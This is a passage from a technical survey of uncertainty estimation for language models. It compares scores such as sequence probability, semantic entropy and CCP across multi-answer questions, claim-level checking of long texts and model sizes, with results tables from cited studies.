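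Written reasoning also changes how many answers are right. Without it, Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 2% of the GSM8k problems correctly, and sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.47 ± 0.05. The models that Vashurin and colleagues tested wrote out their solutions and got 38% and 55% right, and sequence probability was clearly informative for them. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

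Ou and colleagues found that almost all methods had lower AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) and AUARC on GSM8k than on the other datasets, and they infer that uncertainty is harder to measure in mathematics. However, low accuracy alone lowers both metrics. The methods also may not all have scored the same answers. On Qwen3 1.7B, P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.37, yet its AUARC was 12.6%, against about 2% for most other scores. A method that ranks answers worse than chance could hardly have such a high AUARC unless the answers it scored were more accurate to begin with.

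On code, the same model gave these AUROCs for direct answers to the 164 HumanEval problems:

| Score | AUROC | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| BSDetector | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Sequence probability | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| DegMat | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.51 | 0.04 |

Two programs can look quite different and do the same thing, or differ by one character and behave differently, which probably explains why comparing their texts works poorly. Perplexity's lead over sequence probability is less certain, because Ielanskyi and colleagues found that sequence probability did well on code with other models and a different set of problems.

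### The same question in three versions

Datasets differ in topic, format, length and marking all at once. To isolate one cause, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, altered the questions themselves. They started from questions with a list of correct answers and had GPT-5 rewrite each one in three ways, with people checking and correcting the results:

- The single-answer version adds a detail that fits only one item on the list. Any uncertainty should then come from missing knowledge.
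- The several-answer version accepts any item, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- The underspecified version leaves out something the reader needs, as in "When was that building constructed?"

This produced 539 questions of each kind. The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on GPT-4.1 and on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 marked the answers and agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of a sample of answers to each kind of question. Each model gave answers of similar length to all three kinds, so length cannot explain the differences.

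For underspecified questions, only a request for clarification (or a refusal) counted as correct. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, perhaps partly because the prompt told them to provide only the answer. Nearly all of these answers therefore counted as wrong, and a good score had to assign them high uncertainty. The researchers mixed them with single-answer questions, since a set containing only wrong answers offers nothing to rank. These are PRRs averaged over the five models:

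| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and underspecified | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Average over samples | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| DegMat | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
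| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

"Average over samples" is the mean negative log-probability of the sampled answers. Semantic density measures how much of the samples' probability lies close in meaning to the greedy answer. It performs best when each question has one answer, but it does not lead in any other column. On average, all 16 scores perform worse when anything besides missing knowledge causes uncertainty.

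When a question has several valid answers, uncertainty scores are too high for correct answers. If a model divides its probability equally among four correct answers, each has a probability of 0.25 and a negative log-probability of 1.39. A wrong answer to another question with a probability of 0.6 has a negative log-probability of only 0.51, so sequence probability ranks the wrong answer as safer. Consistency scores have the same problem, because two samples from the four correct answers match only a quarter of the time, which gives a DegMat of about 0.75 if similarity is either 0 or 1.

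Underspecified questions have the opposite effect. The model tends to answer one interpretation consistently, so its samples agree and its token probabilities are high. For Gemma 3 12B, uncertainty was typically lower on these questions than on ordinary wrong answers.

The averages conceal large differences between the models, especially for questions with several valid answers:

| Model | Accuracy, single answer | Sequence probability, single | Sequence probability, several | Verbalized confidence, single | Verbalized confidence, several |
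|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.7% | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 0.707 | 0.206 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 0.495 | 0.284 | 0.855 | 0.295 |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 account for almost nine tenths of the average drop in sequence probability. Sequence probability barely changes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, probably because these weaker models often haven't learned any of the valid answers, so a spread of probability still often means that the model lacks an answer. The stronger models have usually learned several, so the spread mostly reflects how many valid answers there are. The figures for GPT-4.1 are noisy because it made only 44 errors on questions with several valid answers.

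Verbalized confidence drops the most, although splitting probability among correct answers should not directly affect a number the model outputs. But on underspecified questions, it is the best of the 16 scores for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, with PRRs of about 0.53, so some models may detect a missing detail even when they answer anyway. For GPT-4.1, its PRR is only 0.305, compared with 0.424 for sequence probability.

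### Why disagreement stops signalling error

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, offer a mathematical account of the problem with several valid answers. They compare two distributions over answers with different meanings: p, the model's own, and p\*, the true one. If a question has one correct answer, p\* gives it a probability of 1. If it has several, as with medicines for type 2 diabetes, p\* divides the probability among them. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

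total = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The aleatoric part, H(p\*), is the entropy of the true distribution. The epistemic part, KL(p\* ‖ p), is the sum of p\* × log(p\*/p) over the answers. It measures how far the model's distribution p is from the true one and is zero only if the two match.

When a question has one correct answer, the epistemic part of the uncertainty reduces to −log p(correct answer), and entropy is a useful indicator of its size. High entropy means that no answer, including the correct one, has a high probability, so the epistemic part must be large. Low entropy means that the model assigns most of the probability to one answer. That answer could be wrong, but confident errors must be rare if the model performs well on average.

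This reasoning fails when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a model gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each. The epistemic part of its uncertainty is zero if all four are equally correct, but log 4, or 1.39, if only one is. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no score computed from that distribution alone can distinguish them, even with more samples or a better way of grouping the samples.

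Low entropy can even indicate error in this sense. If four answers are equally correct but the model assigns one a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.17, while the epistemic part of the uncertainty is 2.08.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known values of p\*. They estimated these by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer, using an entailment model to check the matches. For a question asking for one component of the "fire triangle", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They annotated 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and named the new sets MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, whose questions have single answers.

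The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. The metric was concordance, the chance that the question with the higher score also has the larger epistemic part, so 0.5 is guessing. These are averages over the six models, except that the ensemble score combines the three model families:

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
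| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Probe with a small neural network | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement between models (ensemble) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Tomov and colleagues call performance on ambiguous data near-random. That fits MAQA\* well but is too strong for AmbigQA\*, where individual results range from 0.56 to 0.67. When the task is only to separate questions with epistemic uncertainty above log 2 from the rest, semantic entropy for base Gemma 3 12B has an AUROC of 0.75 on AmbigQA\* and 0.56 on MAQA\*.

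The difference is consistent with the kinds of ambiguity in the two sets. Many AmbigQA\* questions have one dominant answer and so resemble ordinary trivia. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original several-answer questions, likewise found that AUROC fell more on its own questions than on AmbigQA with the move from one answer to several. It notes that most AmbigQA questions are ambiguous in their wording but still call for a single answer.

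As models get larger, semantic entropy works better on one kind of question and worse on the other. Among the base Gemma 3 models, its score rises on TriviaQA from 0.78 with 1 billion parameters to 0.93 with 27 billion, but falls on MAQA\* from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues' explanation for the fall is that small models often don't know the answers, so their responses vary and high entropy still coincides with error. The results of Goloburda and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

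How serious the failure is depends on what counts as an error. A model that always names oxygen as part of the fire triangle is far from p\*, but its answer is always correct. Tomov and colleagues count this as epistemic uncertainty, while Goloburda and colleagues mark it right. Both studies test the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions from MAQA. Sequence probability has a concordance of just 0.52 with the distance from p\*, but a PRR of 0.585 for correctness, almost the same as on single-answer questions. With this model, the score can therefore still help a user who needs one correct answer, but not one who needs to know whether the model's probabilities reflect the real range of answers.

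The values of p\* are also only estimates, and a model can be well informed without matching how often Wikipedia mentions a fact. However, taking the counts from either of two large training collections instead of Wikipedia made little difference, changing semantic entropy's concordance for the base Gemma 3 12B on MAQA\* by at most 0.02.

### Which scores suited which task

| Task property | Best scores | Models |
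|---|---|---|
| A few fixed options | Sequence probability, CCP | Stable LM 2 12B, Mistral 7B |
| A few fixed options, text access only | Verbalized confidence | GPT-4o mini |
| Short free-form answers | DegMat, with SAR close behind | Stable LM 2 12B, Mistral 7B |
| Arithmetic with written working | HUQ-MD on Stable LM, CCP on Mistral | Stable LM 2 12B, Mistral 7B |
| Translation, graded by COMET | SAR on Stable LM, mean token entropy on Mistral | Stable LM 2 12B, Mistral 7B |
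| Translation, graded by AlignScore | DegMat on Stable LM, Eccentricity on Mistral | Stable LM 2 12B, Mistral 7B |
| Summaries, graded by AlignScore | DegMat, semantic entropy (nearly all summaries were poor) | Stable LM 2 12B, Mistral 7B |
| Code without written reasoning | Perplexity, BSDetector (only 164 problems) | Qwen3 1.7B |
| Several valid answers, any one accepted | Semantic entropy and the average over samples, by tiny margins | Four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, GPT-4.1 |
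| Missing detail in the question | CoCoA variants on average; verbalized confidence on Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B | The same five models |
| Several valid answers, compared with their true distribution | None reliable; probes slightly ahead on MAQA\* | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B |

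## Tests on long texts and individual claims

A single uncertainty score suits an answer that is either right or wrong, but a biography or a long explanation usually mixes correct and incorrect claims. If texts make 25 claims each, and each claim independently has a 97% chance of being right, more than half of the texts will contain an error. Rejecting those texts would discard many correct claims, and a warning on a whole text wouldn't show the reader which claims to check.

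Whole-text scores can also be nearly uncorrelated with accuracy. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had models write biographies and measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The correlation between this share and length-normalized sequence probability was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they instead scored each claim by its support in other sampled biographies and averaged the scores, the correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.73 across five models.

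Researchers therefore split a text into claims, then score and check each one separately. Usually they instruct a language model to list every factual statement as a sentence that makes sense alone. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about her birthplace and another about her prizes. For white-box methods, each claim must also be matched to the tokens that express it in the original text. Sequence probability and CCP then use only those tokens.

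### Biographies in four languages

Vashurin and colleagues included a claim-level test in LM-Polygraph. Instruction-tuned models wrote biographies of 100 people in each setting, and GPT-4 marked the extracted claims as supported, unsupported or unknown. The researchers dropped the unknown claims, which were at most 8% of the total. These are the AUROCs for detecting unsupported claims:

| Model and language | Claims | Unsupported | CCP | Sequence probability | Perplexity | P(True) |
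|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 2,499 | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Jais 13B, English | 1,100 | 16.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 1,031 | 17.4% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 3,104 | 58.6% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 2,703 | 20.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

CCP has the best score in every row, though it ties with P(True) in Chinese, and its lead on Jais in English is within the margins of error. Its advantage over sequence probability is larger here than on most short questions, probably because a biography can continue in many directions at almost any point. These alternatives lower the probability the model assigns to a true claim, but CCP ignores those that would have started a different claim.

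The weaker results in Russian and Chinese are hard to attribute to language, because a different model generated the biographies in each language. Jais generated biographies in both English and Arabic, and CCP did better in Arabic.

Marking errors probably explain part of the gap. GPT-4's marks matched those of human annotators on 98% of sampled English claims, but on 89% in each of the other three languages. If a fifth of the claims are unsupported and a score has a true AUROC of 0.76, random errors in 2% of the marks would lower the measured AUROC to 0.74, and errors in 11% would lower it to 0.67. Marking errors alone could account for about half the difference between CCP's results for Mistral in English and Yi in Chinese. But the human samples contained only 97 to 275 claims per language, and CCP reached an AUROC of 0.73 in Arabic despite the same 89% agreement.

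### Turning a claim back into a question

Most uncertainty methods were not designed for individual claims. Vashurin and colleagues left consistency methods out of this test, reasoning that sampled texts may differ too much and omit some of the claims. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to apply short-answer methods to claims.

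Suppose a model writes a biography of an imaginary engineer, Marta Klein, and one of the claims is "Marta Klein was born in Graz." The three strategies treat it as follows:

1. Direct scoring keeps the original request, "Tell me a bio of Marta Klein", and treats the claim as the answer. Sequence probability then measures how likely the model is to answer with exactly this sentence, which is improbable even if the model is sure of the birthplace. Semantic entropy and EigV, which score the question and not the answer, give every claim in the biography the same value.
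2. Question generation has the model write a question that the claim would answer, "Where was Marta Klein born?", and scores the claim as a reply to it. If the model favours Linz over Graz, the claim now gets a low probability for a relevant reason.
3. Question and answer generation asks the model the new question and lets it answer afresh. If it answers "Linz", the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty. If it answers "Graz", the uncertainty method scores this new answer.

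Bakman and colleagues tested the strategies with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on 50 prompts from each of two datasets. FactScore-Bio contains prompts for biographies, and LongFact-Objects covers 38 subjects, including companies and historical events. Each combination of model and dataset produced between 1,049 and 1,780 claims.

The third strategy generally did best and direct scoring worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores improved the second and third strategies with few exceptions. The third strategy may have done well partly because it gives mismatched answers maximum uncertainty, whichever scoring method is used.

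Even so, Bakman and colleagues found clearly lower PRR on long texts than on short questions. On TriviaQA, the best of their 19 methods had a PRR of 0.78 with Llama 3 8B and 0.77 with GPT-4o mini. On long texts, results were better for biographies than for LongFact's wider range of subjects. The strategies also take a lot of computation. Llama's texts averaged about 35 claims, so asking five questions per claim requires writing and answering about 175 questions per text, before drawing any extra samples.

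### Comparing a claim with other drafts

Bouchard and colleagues tested an approach that takes less computation and needs only the model's text output. The model writes ten more responses to the original prompt, and an NLI model estimates how strongly each one entails the claim. The average of these estimates is the claim's confidence score. If seven of the ten new biographies say that Marta Klein was born in Graz, the score is about 0.7.

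Under the entailment method, a draft biography that omits a woman's birthplace counts against a claim about where she was born, just as a draft that names a different city does. For every model and dataset, this method predicted errors better than two variants, one that ignores drafts that omit the fact and one that counts them as agreement. Omissions were apparently informative, even though they had been the reason for doubting that consistency methods could work on individual claims.

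The researchers used 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. These are AUROCs averaged over the five:

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment of each claim by other drafts | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Graph of claims and drafts (closeness centrality) | 0.77 | 0.68 |
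| Verbalized confidence for each claim | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between answers to a question about each claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Entailment of each sentence by other drafts | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The graph method pools the claims from all drafts, links each claim to the drafts that entail it, and gives high confidence to claims with short paths to the rest of the graph. It improves little on plain entailment, even though it requires the system to split every draft into claims.

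The question-based method does worst among the claim-level methods. This seems to contradict Bakman and colleagues, but the two teams used the questions differently. Bakman and colleagues check whether the new answer matches the claim, while Bouchard and colleagues measure only whether the new answers match each other. If the model wrote "Graz" in the biography but answers "Linz" every time it is asked, the first procedure flags the claim and the second gives it high confidence. Bakman and colleagues also compared their strategies only with direct scoring, not with entailment by other drafts, so both sets of results can be right.

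Some claims are also hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and writer, so disagreement between answers no longer indicates error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the expected answer. A different question-based design may still do better. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) combines questioning with agreement between samples and reports better results than competing methods on two long-text datasets.

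For a text with 25 claims, the question method as Bouchard and colleagues ran it needs about 176 extra generations, compared with 11 for entailment. Using more than five drafts barely improved the entailment results.

Claim scores also allow a system to edit a text instead of rejecting it. When the researchers removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. The edited text is shorter, however, and a reader who sees only that version can't tell what the system removed.

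### Short answers in four European languages

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for white-box scores in English, French, Spanish and German. It contains 20,751 claims from 4,873 answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each question can be answered from a single Wikipedia page. The answers average 24.5 tokens, so the benchmark tests whether scores can locate an error within a sentence or two, rather than within a page.

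Its splitter uses rules instead of a language model. It starts a new claim at punctuation marks and common function words, so it cuts "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" before "was". The pieces are often not full statements, but the method always gives the same result, takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers, and assigns every token to a claim. With an earlier splitter based on a language model, about 5% of claims could not be traced to their tokens.

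| Score | AUROC | Extra time, relative to generation |
|---|---|---|
| CCP (adapted) | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR (adapted) | 0.746 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the chosen tokens | 0.732 | 0.5% |

CCP again performed best, but it beat the plain probability of the chosen tokens by only 0.04 and more than doubled the total computing time. Multiplying the token scores within a claim worked better than averaging them or taking the maximum. All the methods did better in English than in the other languages. Dentan and colleagues attribute this to the NLI models, which are strongest in English, but that can't explain the drop for scores that don't use an NLI model.

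An AUROC of 0.77 still leaves many errors undetected. At a threshold that flags 10% of the correct claims, CCP catches 48% of the wrong ones. At a threshold where four in five flagged claims are wrong, it catches only 23.5%.

These figures come from a set that excludes the hardest cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 marked every claim, and the researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims. This removed a quarter of the answers but 39% of the claims. The discarded answers averaged 8.5 claims and the remaining ones 4.3, because a longer answer gives the models more chances to disagree. After filtering, agreement between two human annotators rose from 0.80 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The filter made the marks more reliable but left fewer long or debatable answers in the test.

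### Errors from splitting and fact-checking

Claim-level comparisons have two sources of error that short-answer tests lack. Splitting a text into claims can omit or distort some of them, and the fact-checker must judge claims without reference answers.

Splitting text into claims seems fairly accurate. Two researchers on the study by Bouchard and colleagues read 410 claims extracted by Gemini 2.5 Flash. One claim misrepresented the source text, 13 did not make sense alone, and the model missed three others.

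A bigger problem is that claims from one text are not independent. In the study by Bakman and colleagues, Llama 3 8B generated a biography in which the actor Andrew Shue appears in the film *Mallrats* with Jason Lee and Jeremy London. The splitter turned this into three claims, one for the role and one for each co-star. If Shue wasn't in the film, a single mistake counts three times. A test with 1,700 claims from 50 texts therefore provides much less evidence than a test with 1,700 separate questions.

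Fact-checking is less reliable than splitting. When GPT-4o re-marked samples of claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had marked, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of whole sentences. Agreement was similar whether Gemini 2.5 Flash or another model had written the text, so there was little sign that Gemini marked its own text more leniently. But both models checked claims against the same Wikipedia article, which can omit true facts, so a correct but obscure claim can be marked as an error. The model that wrote the text may also be less certain of obscure facts, in which case an uncertainty score is credited with detecting a mistake that doesn't exist.

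*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids both steps by using tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying matrices, predicting what a program returns, and replacing every letter of a DNA sequence with its complement. A program grades each element and line. The study tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

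Ranking single elements remained difficult even without a fallible judge. When the researchers compared elements only within the same output, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7. This comparison matters because a reader with one text needs to know which of its claims to doubt. Bakman and colleagues pooled claims from all texts, which also rewards a score that only separates easy subjects from hard ones.

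Whole lines were easier to rank than single elements, whereas Bouchard and colleagues found an advantage for claims over sentences. The different scores may explain this. Amit and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of the tokens in a line, so a low-probability token anywhere in it can affect the score. An NLI model scores a whole sentence at once, including any parts missing from the other drafts. The sum of log-probabilities, which ranks outputs exactly as sequence probability does, was the best ranking score in Amit and colleagues' tests, ahead of perplexity and verbalized confidence. They did not test CCP or consistency methods.

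The exact marking compares elements by position, so if a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the letters after it count as wrong even if the model converted them correctly. This penalizes methods that rightly assign those letters low uncertainty, which may have lowered some of the within-output results.

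## Comparisons across model sizes

Many of the rankings so far come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and may not hold for larger ones. Researchers who compare model sizes often treat three questions as one: whether larger models have lower uncertainty scores, whether they are better calibrated, and whether their scores better separate right answers from wrong ones.

An invented pair of models shows how the answers can differ. Both give the same answers to five questions:

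| Answer | Confidence, small model | Confidence, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Right | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Average uncertainty (1 minus confidence) is 0.40 for the small model and 0.07 for the large one. Ranking the answers by uncertainty gives the same order for both models, so both have an AUROC of 0.83. The large model is less well calibrated, because both models are right 60% of the time, which matches the small model's average confidence but not the large model's 93%.

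The belief that larger models are better at judging what they know goes back largely to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were better calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions and better at evaluating their own answers with P(True).

### When larger models have larger prediction sets

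Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that larger models may display greater uncertainty. But they measured something else, the size of a prediction set, which is the list of options that remain plausible for a question. They turned five tasks into multiple-choice questions with six options and built the sets by conformal prediction. In its simpler version, the procedure has three steps:

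1. On half of the questions, record the probability that the model gives to the correct option.
2. Find the threshold that this probability reaches on 90% of those questions.
3. On each remaining question, put every option that reaches the threshold into the set.

The sets should then contain the correct option about 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.08, a question whose options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a set containing the first three options. The average set size measures the model's uncertainty.

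This measure depends on both accuracy and the severity of errors. If a model is wrong on more than a tenth of the questions and gives the correct option almost no probability when it is wrong, the threshold must be very low to reach 90% coverage. A threshold that low can let extra options into the sets even on questions the model gets right.

In practice, the average set size over the five tasks fell with model size in all five series that Ye and colleagues compared. These are the results for Qwen:

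| Model | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 42.3% | 3.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 59.9% | 2.63 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.0% | 2.17 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.1% | 2.06 |

The exceptions are on single tasks. The five model series allow 40 comparisons between a model and the next larger one on the same task, and the average set grew in five of them. In reading comprehension, for instance, it grew from 1.74 options with Qwen 14B to 1.90 with Qwen 72B, although the larger model was more accurate. Two of the six options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", were never correct. With those two removed, the average set grew only in the Qwen reading comprehension comparison.

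Even that difference of 0.16 between two models is weak evidence, because the published set sizes average two versions of the procedure whose results can differ by much more. In reading comprehension, the two versions gave Qwen 14B average set sizes of 1.00 and 2.47 options. The version with the larger sets included the correct option 98.8% of the time instead of the intended 90%, so part of their size comes from unneeded coverage.

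### Eighty models on one exam

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It compares three scores that need only one response: a token-probability score based on perplexity, a confidence the model states as a number, and a confidence a judge model infers from hedging words such as "probably". It concludes that larger models generally have lower ECE and higher AUROC, though the gains level off as size increases.

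Most of the 80 models differ in more than size. The Qwen3 series is a cleaner test because its models had similar training. For this series, Tao and colleagues also sampled ten more answers per question and measured how often these agreed with the original. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Accuracy | Token probabilities | Stated number | Hedging words | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
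| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.9% | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.2% | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.7% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Agreement between samples is the only method that performs best on the largest model. The stated number performs best at 8 billion parameters, and the hedging score gets worse as model size increases from 1.7 billion. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of doubt. The judge tended to give such responses high uncertainty, and many of them were wrong. The high AUROC of the hedging score on the smallest models therefore comes partly from detecting failures to follow instructions.

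The models were also not all scored on the same questions, because the researchers dropped responses that their software could not parse. For Qwen3 0.6B, they dropped up to 5,000 of about 12,000 responses.

Calibration improves more steadily. The ECE of the stated confidence falls from 0.663 on the smallest model to 0.228 on the largest, apparently because the larger models are right more often while stating much the same confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding accuracy to ECE then gives the average confidence, which is between 0.90 and 0.93 for all six models. The fall in ECE therefore doesn't show that larger models are better at judging which of their answers are right, since it would also occur if every model stated 90% for every answer.

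Reasoning can affect AUROC more than model size does. Qwen3 models can write out long reasoning before they answer. With reasoning turned on, the three single-response scores had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.81 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning. When both models used reasoning, the AUROC of the token-probability score was almost the same for 1.7 billion parameters (0.786) as for 32 billion (0.791).

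Model size can be ambiguous. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Without reasoning, it had higher AUROCs than Qwen3 32B on all three single-response scores, but a lower AUROC for agreement between samples and a higher ECE on all four scores.

### Twenty models grading proposed answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *UBENCH*, found no clear link between model size and reliability. Each of the benchmark's 11,978 items shows the model a question with a proposed answer, either right or wrong. The model picks one of ten confidence ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and the midpoint becomes its confidence. The researchers ranked 20 models by the average of four calibration errors. GPT-4o came first, Llama 3 8B seventh, and Llama 3.1 70B fifteenth.

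The apparent effect of size depends on which of the errors one looks at:

| Model | ECE | Average of four errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The largest model in each series has the lowest ECE, but an average of four measures reverses the order for Llama and InternLM. One of the four is the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, which may contain few answers. For Llama 3.1, this error rises from 0.56 to 0.60 as model size increases, while ECE falls.

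UBench gives weak evidence that larger models are worse calibrated. It gives no evidence about ranking, since all four of its metrics measure calibration. It tests how well a model grades answers it did not write, which may differ from how well it grades its own.

### Lower scores or better estimates?

Ou and colleagues report that uncertainty estimates fall as model size increases for every method they evaluated on the open models, and they call this an empirical scaling law. Their evidence comes from only two sizes in each of two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, which is too few to determine the shape of such a law.

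A lower average is appropriate if the larger model is right more often. It would also appear if the larger model were simply more confident about everything, as in the invented example. To tell these apart, one has to look at calibration and ranking, and on TriviaQA they often move in different directions:

| Score and models | AUROC, smaller model | AUROC, larger model | ECE, smaller model | ECE, larger model |
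|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| P(True), Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Verbalized confidence, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| P(True), Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

Verbalized confidence on Qwen3 is the only case in which both calibration and ranking improve with model size. P(True) ranks answers much better on the larger Qwen3 model but is no better calibrated. On the larger Llama model, both self-assessment methods are better calibrated but worse at ranking answers.

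On Llama, the ECE of sequence probability rises from 0.29 on the smaller model to 0.52 on the larger one, because the confidences are close to zero on both and the larger model answers more questions correctly. Higher accuracy alone can therefore make a score look better calibrated on a larger model if its confidences are too high, and worse if they are too low. The trend that Ou and colleagues describe does appear in the scores, but it is not evidence of better estimation.

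### Smaller models with better rankings

The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues include two pairs of models from the same family. These are AUROCs for the smaller and larger model of each pair:

| Dataset and score | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Falcon 11B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, sequence probability | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.668 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA, DegMat | 0.746 | 0.715 | 0.710 | 0.722 |
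| SciQ, sequence probability | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.797 | 0.674 |
| SciQ, DegMat | 0.725 | 0.699 | 0.771 | 0.626 |

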